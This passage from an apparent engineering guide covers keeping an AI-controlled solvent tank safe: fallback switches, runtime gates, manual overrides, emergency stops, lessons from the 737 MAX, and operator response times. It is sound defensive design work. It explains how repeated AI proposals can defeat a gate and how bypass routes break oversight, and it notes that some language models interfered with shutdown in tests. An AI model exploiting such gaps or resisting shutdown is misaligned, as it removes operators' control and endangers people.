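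A filter reduces performance less than a switch does, because the AI can still choose most of its commands. But it leaves a faulty AI in control. If the AI commanded full inflow while the outflow was running, the filter would hold the tank at 2.9 m indefinitely, whereas the PID controller would bring it back to 2.0 m. A designer can combine the two and switch to the PID controller if the filter has been altering commands for, say, five minutes.

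Engineers disagree about whether filters or switches move actuators more roughly. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters make smooth changes and warn that switches may flip rapidly back and forth. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues object that filters also produce rapid changes near the boundary, where small fluctuations turn the constraint on and off. On the tank, the filter is gentler, though not perfectly smooth. A fluctuation of 0.05 m in the reading would move the filter's limit by 0.1 cubic metres a minute, but it could make a simple switch alternate between fully opening and shutting the valve.

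Jäger and colleagues' other objections are harder to answer. Many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for complicated equipment the computer may not finish in time or may find no solution. They also criticise *blending*, which mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. If the AI steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the averaged command may send the vehicle straight into it.

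Finding a barrier function is difficult for complex equipment, so some engineers train a neural network to supply one. The network may be wrong, so someone has to verify it as well. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, reduce this work by checking the function only where the system could go next. With 100 points for each of six variables, a check needs a trillion points to cover every state, but only about 100 to cover one path. Their monitor looks far enough ahead to warn before the system enters a region where the function fails, if each check finishes before the next observation.

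### Handing over the valve smoothly

A PID controller that has been running in the background can move the valve abruptly when it takes over. Suppose the AI holds the tank at 2.2 m for two hours to save energy upstream, while the PID controller has a target of 2.0 m. The PID controller can't correct the 0.2 m error because its output isn't connected to the valve. If it adjusts the inflow by 0.2 cubic metres a minute for each metre of error that lasts a minute, it accumulates a correction of −4.8 cubic metres a minute over the two hours. When it takes over, it shuts the inlet, although nothing is wrong with the level.

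*Bumpless transfer* prevents such a jump. The standby controller receives the actual valve position as an extra input and continually adjusts its internal state so that its own output matches, as MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer with a Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controller* demonstrates. At the handover, it therefore starts from the AI's last valve position. The controller may still move the valve suddenly just after the switch. To prevent this too, the control engineers Cheong and Safonov reset the fast and slow parts of the controller separately.

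An engineer quoted on ISA Interchange, the International Society of Automation's blog, reports that bumpless transfer nearly always also means that a controller switched to automatic uses the current measurement as its target. This is convenient for an operator who has just brought the plant to a good level by hand. But if the PID controller took over at 3.4 m and used that as its target, it would try to keep the tank there.

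A smooth start is also wrong when the AI's last command is the problem. If the inlet is fully open at 3.4 m and the PID controller eases it shut over four minutes, the level rises another 0.6 m and reaches the top of the tank unless the safety valve stops it. The tank therefore needs two kinds of handover. After a lost heartbeat at a normal level, the PID controller should start from the current valve position. At the switching boundary, it should shut the valve at full speed and begin normal control only once the level has stopped rising.

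### Returning control to the AI

If the AI regained control of the valve as soon as the gauge read less than 3.4 m, noise in the reading could switch control back and forth every few seconds. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* warns that such chattering can wear out an actuator and make the whole system unstable. The usual fix is *hysteresis*, a gap between the conditions for losing and regaining control. On the tank, the AI could lose control at 3.4 m and regain it at 2.2 m.

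Hysteresis stops the chattering but doesn't repair the AI. Suppose a fault makes the AI hold the inflow at its cap of 1.5 cubic metres a minute while the outflow is running. The level climbs from 2.2 m to 3.4 m in 24 minutes, then drops back in 12 minutes with the inlet shut. The fallback would take control 40 times a day, and each time the tank would depend on the switch working.

Hobbs and colleagues call a switch *latched* if it stays with the fallback until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular state of the equipment or a decision by someone who has investigated the problem. Auto GCAS releases the aircraft as soon as it is clear of the ground, because a pilot who is awake should have control back quickly. The tank can run on the PID controller for weeks with only some extra energy use, so its release condition can be stricter.

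After a brief network failure, the AI might regain control once the link has worked for 10 minutes, the level has stayed between 1.8 m and 2.2 m, and an operator agrees. After a takeover at 3.4 m, someone should find the cause first. In both cases, the AI can calculate commands while it waits, without sending them to the valve, so that engineers can see whether they make sense. When it regains control, it should start from the PID controller's valve position. If there is a second takeover within a day, the AI should stay off until engineers have reviewed that takeover.

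Release conditions can be too strict. In one pendulum test, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the balancing controller was allowed to take over. If the tank's AI could regain control only when the level was exactly 2.0 m with no fluctuation, it might never do so, and operators would be tempted to bypass the rule.

### A robot with two fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of Simplex, with two conventional fallback controllers, on a wheeled urban delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The slower controller could recover from more states, and the faster one returned the robot to its path more quickly. Before each command took effect, the switch predicted the robot's resulting position and heading, and allowed the command if at least one fallback could recover from there. During a recovery, the slower controller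 could hand over to the faster one.

Whether a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. Jäger and colleagues calculated the recoverable states in advance for many ranges of curvature, and the robot used only the ranges that matched the path ahead. This gave the main controller more room than a single boundary covering every possible bend would have. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle.

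In 4,000 simulated runs in which a fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m. With both fallbacks available, it drifted an average of 0.44 m before the switch acted, compared with 0.41 m for the slower controller alone and 0.39 m for the faster one. Having both fallbacks therefore let the main controller stay in control for only another 3 to 5 cm of drift.

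These simulations used the same simplified equations as the safety calculation, which indicated that looking one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, one cycle was not enough, and the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m. The error was even larger on the real robot.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, slower fallback | Largest deviation, faster fallback | Largest deviation, both |
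|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Only the longest look-ahead kept the robot within 1 m in every arrangement. With a 0.5-second look-ahead, the robot stayed within the limit when either fallback was used alone, but crossed it in 3 of 43 interventions when the two were combined. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to switches to the faster controller during a recovery. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a second fallback brings a modest gain and adds another handover that can go wrong.

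In a final test, a neural network that had learned from human driving steered the robot along an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the fallback stepped in about once per run, for around a second. Jäger and colleagues left out interventions at the start and end of the track. Three runs with a competent driver are weak evidence of how the fallback would handle a bad one, so the tests with deliberate faults are better evidence. They also show that a machine can be unsafe even when the calculation behind it is correct, so the tank's 3.4 m likewise needs a test with the real valve.

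### When the AI can try again

Simplex normally judges one command at a time from one controller. Newer AI systems often produce several proposals, or try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that this can defeat a check that looks reliable. They study a *runtime gate*, which accepts a proposal or hands control to the fallback. Suppose every proposal is unsafe, meaning that the fallback might not be able to recover afterwards, and that each has a 5 percent chance of passing by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* proposals passes is:

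1 − 0.95^*k*

If a gate has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting each unsafe proposal, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40 percent after ten tries and 92 percent after fifty. An AI that keeps producing different proposals until one is accepted can therefore get past the gate without intending to.

These figures depend on whether the gate's errors are independent. If the gate makes the same error on every proposal, the chance stays at 5 percent however often the AI tries. If the errors never coincide, it reaches 50 percent after ten tries and 100 percent after twenty. A designer could allow at most ten tries and tighten the check to a 0.5 percent chance of error on each, which keeps the total at or below 5 percent in every case. But that limit applies to a single decision, and an AI that sets a valve every minute makes 60,000 decisions in 1,000 hours.

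Wan and colleagues address this by having the gate judge all possible commands before it considers the AI's proposal. The gate first finds every state consistent with the measurements. It then lists the commands that are safe in all of those states, and accepts a proposal only if it is on the list. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 3.0 m with a possible error of 0.05 m, and the outflow is unknown. Under the filter's formula, the safe inflows run from 0 to 2 × (3.4 − 3.05) = 0.7 cubic metres a minute. The gate will therefore refuse an inflow of 0.9, no matter how often the AI proposes it.

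They prove that, in the worst case, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the list contains any unsafe command at all. The number of tries no longer matters, and neither does the AI. If the list follows from the measurements by fixed calculation, the chance of harm over the whole run is at most:

chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated range + remaining risk in the design of the fallback and its limits

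The first term is easy to underestimate. If each of 13 measurements has a range that contains the true value 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values at once only 51 percent of the time.

Adelard warns that retraining can change an AI's behaviour unpredictably. The result implies that engineers could retrain or replace an AI behind such a gate without repeating the safety argument, as long as they didn't change the state estimate, the list or the fallback. A worse AI would trigger the fallback more often but would not raise the limit on risk. However, the proof covers only a single gate and assumes the model of the equipment is correct, and the robot tests show how much can go wrong when it isn't.

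It also depends on a *no-bypass rule*: the AI must have no route to the actuator except through the gate. A maintenance connection that lets the AI's computer write directly to the valve would break the rule. So would a shortcut that skips the check when the AI reports high confidence, because an AI that always reported high confidence would never be checked. The AI may safely suggest removing commands from the list, since a removal cannot allow any new command.

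### States that look alike

The gate cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 2.0 m. Either it is working, and raising the inflow to 1.5 cubic metres a minute is safe, or it stuck some time ago, the true level is 3.6 m and the same command is dangerous. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any gate that has to decide in such a case:

*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1

Here *a* is the chance that the gate's list contains an unsafe command in the dangerous state, *b* is the chance that it refuses the useful command in the harmless state, and *d* measures how well the available readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the readings are identical, *d* is 0, and a gate that keeps *a* to 1 percent must refuse the useful command at least 99 percent of the time in the harmless state, whatever algorithm it uses. A second gauge that raised *d* to 0.9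 would allow both error rates to be as low as 5 percent.

The tank can still be operated safely. The designer can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example with an overflow pipe that keeps the level below 3.0 m. The gate can restrict the AI to commands that are safe in both states, or hand control to the fallback. Handing over control works only if the fallback doesn't need to tell the states apart either. The PID controller reads the same stuck gauge as the AI, so here the fallback has to be a preset valve position or the safety valve, which has its own sensor.

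The gate can sometimes get more information by acting, which the theorem allows for. Shutting the inlet for two minutes is a safer way to test whether the gauge responds than raising the inflow, which would be reckless at a true level of 3.6 m. If the outflow is running, a working gauge should show a drop of 0.2 m. If the reading stays at 2.0 m, either the gauge has stuck or the outflow has stopped, and in both cases the AI should not be allowed to open the valve further.

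## Building the manual override

An automatic switch responds only to conditions that a sensor measures. An operator walking past the solvent tank may notice a leaking pipe joint or a colleague working on the outlet, and the level gauge detects neither. The operator needs a way to take control that works even if the AI's computer has crashed or the monitors have detected no fault.

### Four kinds of override

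*Rejecting a command* blocks one action and leaves the AI in control. *Pausing the AI* transfers control to the fallback controller. With *manual control*, a person sets the actuator. An *emergency stop* immediately puts the equipment into a safe state, regardless of who or what was controlling it.

Sharma and Pursiainen use the term human-in-the-loop for an AI that cannot act without approval, and human-on-the-loop for one that acts until a person interrupts it. The tank's AI needs approval only for an inflow above 1.5 cubic metres a minute, which it rarely requests. An operator can reject that request, but needs one of the stronger overrides to stop anything else the AI does.

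To compare them, a designer can trace each signal from the person's hand to the valve and list the parts that could block it.

| Override | Route on the tank | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a command | Control-room screen, network, software that checks the AI's commands | A fault in any of these |
| Pause the AI | Panel switch, selector beside the valve, PID controller, inlet valve | A failed selector or PID controller, a stuck gauge, a jammed inlet valve |
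| Take manual control | Panel switch and buttons, selector, inlet valve | A failed selector, a jammed inlet valve |
| Emergency stop | Button, wire, safety valve | A jammed safety valve |

If the gauge sticks, pausing the AI doesn't help, because the PID controller reads the same gauge. Manual control still works if the operator can measure the level another way. If the inlet valve jams open, only the emergency stop helps, because it shares no valve, controller or wiring with the AI.

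An operator needs a working screen, network and software to reject an AI's request. Having requests expire unless someone approves them removes most of the danger, because a frozen screen then blocks the command. A rejection should also stay in force for, say, ten minutes. Otherwise the AI could repeat the request a second later, and the operator might eventually give in.

### Keeping the AI out of the path

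The cheapest override to build is a stop button on the AI's own web page. Pressing it sends the server that runs the AI a message to stop sending commands. If the server has frozen, the button won't work. Some language models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so a designer should not rely on the AI's cooperation.

Placing the override between the AI and the valve solves both problems. On the tank, a selector connects the inlet valve to the AI, the PID controller or the operator's panel, one at a time. After the operator turns the switch, the AI can keep sending commands, but they no longer reach the valve.

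The selector also gives the person priority. If the valve obeyed whichever command came last, an AI that sent a new position every second would undo the operator's setting within a second. Some aircraft instead let the pilot overpower the autopilot. Fear of Landing's *Man vs Machine*, an account of an autopilot that would not switch off, describes a design in which this takes more than 50 pounds (23 kg) of force on the control column. The pilot doesn't have to find a switch, but has to keep up the force for as long as the autopilot resists.

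Only a person should be able to return control to the AI. The AI's software must have no means of moving the selector, and restarting its computer or installing an update must leave the selector where it was. Nor should a timer return the valve to the AI after ten minutes without input, because the operator may be at the outlet pipe finding out why the flow stopped.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An override that is independent of the automation can still fail to save lives. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which was conventional software, not AI. When a sensor showed the aircraft's nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots could disconnect the stabiliser's electric drive with two cut-out switches in the cockpit.

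Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to a notice from Australia's transport safety bureau, ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019). A faulty sensor had set off MCAS repeatedly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the crew never used the cut-out switches, although another crew had used them in similar circumstances the night before and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators found that the aircraft's log did not mention that the earlier crew had needed the procedure, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots knew, according to findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

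The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the switches, on 10 March 2019. The times below come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by EAIB, Ethiopia's accident investigators. Lower stabiliser values mean more nose-down trim, and 4 units is neutral.

| Time | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 2.1 units (4.6 before) |
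| 05:40:14 | The captain raises the nose with the electric trim for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again and the captain counters it with the electric trim | 2.3 |
| About 05:40:38 | The crew move the switches to cut-out | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, which has no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it isn't working | 2.3 |
| About 05:43:11 | The crew restore the electric drive and trim briefly | 2.3 |
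| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for the last time | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | |

All 157 people on board died. The switches worked, as the third command shows, but they left the stabiliser where MCAS and the captain's partial correction had put it. They also disabled the pilots' electric trim, the easiest way to correct its position. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg).

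The crew then had only the trim wheel, which moves the stabiliser by hand. *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a forum post by Magnis that quotes the investigators' earlier report, describes tests of the wheel on a ground rig. Nobody could turn it with one hand, and turning it with two took 30 to 40 pounds of force. The rig could only reproduce a stabiliser error of 1.5 units, and the error on the flight was 2.5, so the real wheel was probably even harder to turn. The crew could not correct the error while the override was on, and switching it off to make the correction let the fault return.

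The pilots' corrections could also reactivate MCAS, which is undesirable in an override. FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator's review, explains that releasing the electric trim switch reset MCAS. If the sensor was still wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could add up to more than the pilots could counter with the control column.

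Investigators disagree about how much blame the crew deserve. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that EAIB named MCAS as the only probable cause, whereas the American investigators wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included. The American position has some merit, because the engines stayed near their take-off setting for most of the flight and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots, which made the controls heavier. But the designers could not count on two pilots to handle the emergency perfectly while a stall warning shook the captain's control column.

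The regulator drew the same conclusion and required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to recover.

### Stop categories and emergency stops

Cutting power to a machine can leave it in a bad position, as happened with the 737's stabiliser drive. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, and a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, according to the wording quoted by Schneider Electric. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on.

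A robot arm carrying a heavy part may coast in a category 0 stop, or sag under the load unless it has a brake. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm before they lose power. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and hold the part up, which protects anyone underneath, but the arm could move again. According to *Stop Categories*, an engineering blog post, the standards permit category 2 only for normal stops, not emergency stops.

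ISO 13850 sets the rules for emergency stops. A single human action must start the stop (ISO, 2006), which rules out menus and confirmation screens. The stop must override all other functions in every operating mode, and ISO (1996) also requires someone to reset it before the machine can restart. The current edition exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Eide and Holt quote the standard as saying that an emergency stop is no substitute for safeguarding. They also warn that stopping can itself cause harm, for example if a care robot halts while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair. In their proposed procedure, the robot first loses most of its authority and slows down, then returns the patient to a supported position and asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody responds in time, it makes a controlled stop. Eide and Holt have not tested the procedure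 and give no times for its steps, so a designer would have to work those out for each task.

### The tank's controls

The tank needs two separate controls. A switch on the panel gives the operator control of the inlet valve, and a red button closes the safety valve.

When the operator turns the switch, the inlet valve stays where the AI left it, and the operator then moves it with "open" and "close" buttons. A dial would be riskier because, if the last person left it at fully open, turning the switch would open the valve completely. The switch disconnects the AI but not the motor that moves the valve, so the operator keeps the powered control that the Ethiopian crew lost. The valve also has a handwheel in case the motor fails. Someone should try turning the handwheel at full flow and pressure before anyone relies on it.

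An electric current through the red button's contacts holds the safety valve open. Pressing the button breaks the circuit without relying on any software, and a spring shuts the valve. A cut wire or a power failure also shuts it, so most faults in the circuit cause a spurious trip rather than a button failure that goes unnoticed until the button is needed.

The red button is also much faster. In the worst case, the level could rise by 0.3 m while the inlet valve closes, but by only 0.05 m while the safety valve closes. When the tank is nearly full, even an operator who reacts instantly should therefore use the button, not the switch. One button should be in the control room and another at the exit from the tank area, so that nobody has to walk through spilled solvent to reach one.

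The button creates a less obvious hazard at restart. While the safety valve is shut and the outflow is running, the level drops, and a PID controller still in charge of the inlet valve would keep opening it to compensate. When someone reopened the safety valve, solvent would rush in at up to 3 cubic metres a minute. A second set of contacts in the button should therefore close the inlet valve and move the selector to manual. The safety valve closes independently of both actions. Resetting the button only permits a restart, and a person still has to open each valve.

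### What the operator needs to see

Before taking over, an operator needs to know who is controlling the valve, what the AI last did and what will happen next. On the Ethiopian flight, it was hard to tell even who was in control. EAIB found that the automatic throttle had stopped receiving valid commands because of the faulty sensor. The pilots got no explicit alert, and the display kept showing "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1". FAA found that a separate alert, for disagreement between the two angle sensors, worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

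The tank's display should use readings from the selector and the valve sensors, not the commands sent to them, because the AI could still control a valve after confirming that it received a pause request. The display also needs its own connection to these sensors and should show how old each reading is, because a screen fed by the AI's server could freeze on readings that look normal.

Suppose the AI raises the inflow from 1 to 1.5 cubic metres a minute when the tank level is 2.0 m, and the operator then takes over. The display should show that the operator has control, that the AI's last command was to increase the inflow, and that the valve will stay where it is. It should also warn that the tank could overflow in 13 minutes 20 seconds if the outflow has stopped. If the operator then presses the red button, the display should instead warn that the low level will damage the downstream process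 in 15 minutes. Without this second warning, an operator who has just prevented a spill could easily think the emergency was over.

An incident in Western Australia in April 2019 shows why the display must report the result of an override. The stabiliser trim of a Pilatus PC-12, a small aircraft on a medical flight, began to run away shortly after take-off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the pilot had neutralised the fault after two further steps of the emergency procedure and could then have used the backup trim. But the pilot didn't realise this and carried on with the checklist, whose remaining steps disabled the backup.

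### The wrong switch, remote control and a second operator

ATSB's *Pitch trim runaway highlights the importance of pitch trim system training* (2020) describes how the pilot on the same flight had reached for the switch that interrupts the trim but moved the similar one beside it, which interrupts the flaps. The trim therefore kept running and reached its limit within 16 seconds of the warning. The aircraft sank as low as 400 feet above the ground, and the pilot and a doctor both had to pull on the controls to get it back to the airfield.

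The red button and the manual switch on the tank's panel should have different shapes and sit well apart. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, ISO 13850 specifies a red actuator on a yellow background where practicable and measures against accidental operation. A raised collar around the button helps prevent accidental presses without slowing deliberate ones, whereas a locked cover would delay anyone who needs to press it. Returning the valve to the AI can take more steps, such as using a key and confirming the change, because it is never urgent.

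Remote operators depend on a network that may delay or lose their commands, and an attacker may forge or block them. A remote stop is therefore a useful addition to the local buttons but a poor replacement for them. If the link fails while a remote operator has manual control, control of the inlet valve should pass within seconds to the PID controller rather than the AI, because the operator may have taken over for a reason that the AI's computer cannot detect. The system should reject a remote command to open the valve if it arrives late, since the outflow may have stopped in the meantime, but a late command to stop is nearly always still worth obeying. Resetting the red button should require someone at the tank, who can see whether there is a leak.

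Two people can also work against each other. In April 2022, the pilots of an Air France Boeing 777 partly lost control while breaking off a landing in Paris. French investigators attributed this to opposing inputs on the flight controls (Dubois, *Conflicting Crew Inputs Caused Air France 777 Incident, BEA Says*). On the tank, only one panel at a time should control the inlet valve, and every panel should show which panel has control. The person beside the tank should be able to take control away from the control room, since that person can see more and is in greater danger. Anyone may press a stop button at any time, whichever panel has control, and nobody at another panel can cancel the stop.

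### When a person should not be able to override

An operator who takes over the valve from the AI can make the same mistakes as the AI, such as opening the inlet at 3.7 m. Manual control should therefore leave the safety function in place. When the separate safety system trips at 3.8 m, the safety valve must shut and stay shut, even if someone is holding down the "open" button. ISO does not allow even an emergency stop to impair equipment for freeing trapped people.

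An operator may need to bypass an ordinary limit because the sensor is wrong. Suppose the ordinary gauge reads 3.5 m when the true level is 1.5 m. The control system shuts the inlet because the reading is above 3.4 m, and the low level will damage the downstream process in 10 minutes. An operator who has measured the level by hand should be able to use a key to bypass the limit for a few minutes at a time, with an alarm sounding throughout. The risk is acceptable because the safety valve has its own sensor and still works.

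If the safety system's own sensor reads above the limit, the operator should not be able to reopen the valve. If that reading is wrong, the operators may have to shut down the downstream process unnecessarily, but they have time to do so. Reopening the valve when the reading is right could cause a spill that injures people. Maintenance staff who need to disable the safety valve for testing should first shut off the solvent supply by hand.

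MCAS shows why few functions should have this privilege. Relying on one sensor, it pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a danger that did not exist, and it did so again after the pilots had corrected it. A function that no one can overrule needs much better evidence than that, and its action must leave the equipment in a state people can manage. The tank's safety valve qualifies if its sensor is reliable, because closing it by mistake when the tank is at its normal level still leaves 15 minutes for an orderly shutdown.

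## Establishing whether a person can take over in time

Even with a well-designed selector switch and red button, the solvent tank can overflow if nobody reaches them soon enough. *Override latency* is the time from when a person needs to intervene until the override takes effect. The designer has to compare it with the *process safety time*, which is the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nothing stops it.

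### Where the time goes

Override latency has five parts. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the equipment has to respond. The PID controller takes over when the tank level reaches 3.4 m. Suppose the tank also has an alarm at 3.0 m. In the worst case, the level rises at 0.3 m a minute and takes 80 seconds to get from the alarm to the takeover level. The inlet valve takes 60 seconds to close, so an operator who wants it shut by the time the PID controller takes over has 20 seconds to notice the alarm, work out what it means and turn the switch.

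If the AI lets in slightly more solvent than flows out, so that the level rises at only 0.03 m a minute, the same alarm comes 13 minutes 20 seconds before the fallback acts. Whether a person can take over in time therefore depends on both the fault and the person.

Whether a person can take over in time also depends on when timing starts. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for British nuclear inspectors, starts timing when the operators receive an indication that they are needed, whereas the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association starts at the event. On the tank, the worst-case fault has been running for 3 minutes 20 seconds when the level reaches 3.0 m, so half the process safety time has passed before anyone hears an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI coding agents, which can make many more changes in the 30 minutes a monitor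 takes to report the first.

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) describe how to add up the parts of the response time. They ask experienced staff to estimate how long it takes to detect the problem and carry out the response. For understanding and deciding, they use a fixed allowance of 5 minutes in a simple process and 10 in a complex one. The table applies the method to the slow drift, using invented but plausible times for everything except that allowance and the valve.

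| Part of the delay | Operator acts from the panel | Operator measures the level by hand first |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 min | 1 min |
| Understanding and deciding | 5 min | 5 min |
| Acting | 10 s | 10 min |
| Inlet valve closes | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 7 min 10 s | 17 min |

An operator working from the panel can act about six minutes before the fallback does. An operator who first goes out to measure the level acts after the fallback, although the tank would still be about 16 minutes from overflowing. In the worst case, both responses are far too slow.

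Thinking time is the largest item in the first column, and a designer can reduce it by not requiring the operator to diagnose the fault. Adelard's framework for human supervision separates controlling an error, which means stopping it from doing more harm, from explaining it. An operator can move the valve to manual and close it without knowing why the AI was overfilling the tank. ONR accepts a similar argument for crane drivers, who may be credited with reacting in less than the usual 30 minutes because they are already engaged in the task, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop.

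The other remedy is an earlier alarm. If the outflow stops while the inflow is 1 cubic metre a minute, the alarm at 3.0 m gives the operator 4 minutes before the fallback acts. A flow meter on the outlet pipe could sound an alarm as soon as the outflow stops, when the level is still 2.0 m, and give the operator 14 minutes.

### The ten-minute rule

Process plants commonly count an operator's response as protection only if the operator has about 10 minutes to respond. Bridges and colleagues want more than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant to find the problem, and more than 5 if everything happens in the control room. They also want the response to take no more than half of the process safety time. The tank's worst-case process safety time is 6 minutes 40 seconds, and half of that is 3 minutes 20 seconds, so no alarm level can satisfy both conditions.

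The 10-minute figure rests on surprisingly little evidence. Bridges and colleagues trace it to 1983 work by Alan Swain, a human reliability specialist, which suggested that workers in a nuclear control room have a 90 percent chance of a correct diagnosis if they have at least 10 minutes, and 99 percent if they have 40. They add that the decision normally takes less than a minute for the sort of alarm a plant ought to rely on, and that the 10-minute figure persists because of tradition. The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, acknowledged in a companion guide to Swain's handbook that such analysis depended largely on data extrapolated from tasks not directly related to nuclear plants, and on models that nobody had strictly validated.

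Other industries use different response times. International guidance for nuclear plants suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere. API 2350, the American standard for preventing petroleum tanks from overflowing, sets default response times of 60, 45, 30 or 15 minutes depending on the category of tank, according to Inspenet. Even the shortest is more than twice the solvent tank's worst-case time to overflow. ONR acknowledges that its 30-minute rule does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is meant to make designers provide enough automatic protection for the period just after a fault, when operators face many alarms, do not yet know what is happening and are most likely to make mistakes.

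American efforts to find a better-supported number did not produce a general rule. The NRC opened the question in 1978, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the response times of 24 groups of operators in ten simulator exercises. NRC's *Item B-17* records that the regulator closed the question in 2000 without a new requirement, partly because plants had improved their training and emergency procedures. The current American standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time for each manual action. Calculating each time is also better than a general rule for AI-assisted control, because the tank's deadline for the same alarm ranges from 80 seconds to more than 13 minutes.

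Measured times suggest that 10 minutes is often enough to respond to a familiar alarm. Bridges and colleagues report 98 timed drills on 12 alarms at three chemical companies. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and every operator finished within the time limit, which was between 10 and 30 minutes depending on the alarm. But whoever ran the drill handed the operator a card announcing the alarm, so the drills don't show whether operators would have noticed it themselves. The operators also knew what each alarm required. Bridges and colleagues exclude any response that requires diagnosing a novel fault, which limits how far their results apply to AI, because a trained model may well fail in a way that nobody has seen before.

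### Noticing the problem

On 24 July 1994, an explosion injured 26 people at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. In the 11 minutes before it, two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds (HSE, *Better alarm handling*, 2000). No operator can read alarms at that rate, let alone work out which one matters, and an additional alarm about an AI would have made things worse.

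An alarm can also fail because it sounds too often in ordinary operation. Control Global gives the example of an operator who dismisses an alarm "because it rings in all the time". Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts and suggestions from AI decision support can also overwhelm operators and delay their response. If the tank's AI has its own alerts, the designer should therefore keep them separate from the 3.0 m alarm, which should have a distinct sound and a message giving the required action.

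Too little activity causes a different problem. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report the rare double steps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a simulated flying task while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when it was constant.

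Both are laboratory tasks that lasted a couple of hours at most. A plant operator has longer to get used to a system that works. If the tank has one real fault in 1,000 hours and five crews share the shifts, each crew meets a real fault about once in 30 weeks. It is better to monitor the tank with an independent sensor and give operators work that keeps them informed about it, such as a short round of readings every hour. Asking them to watch the screen harder is not a credible remedy when faults are this rare.

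### Understanding it, with wrong advice on the screen

Researchers have studied takeovers most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they held a phone or looked away from the road, and faster when the situation was urgent or the takeover request came as a sound or vibration.

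The urgency effect matters for designers because much of the research tests people in emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A designer who allowed 2.7 seconds would give many of them too little time, and safety depends on how long the slowest people take.

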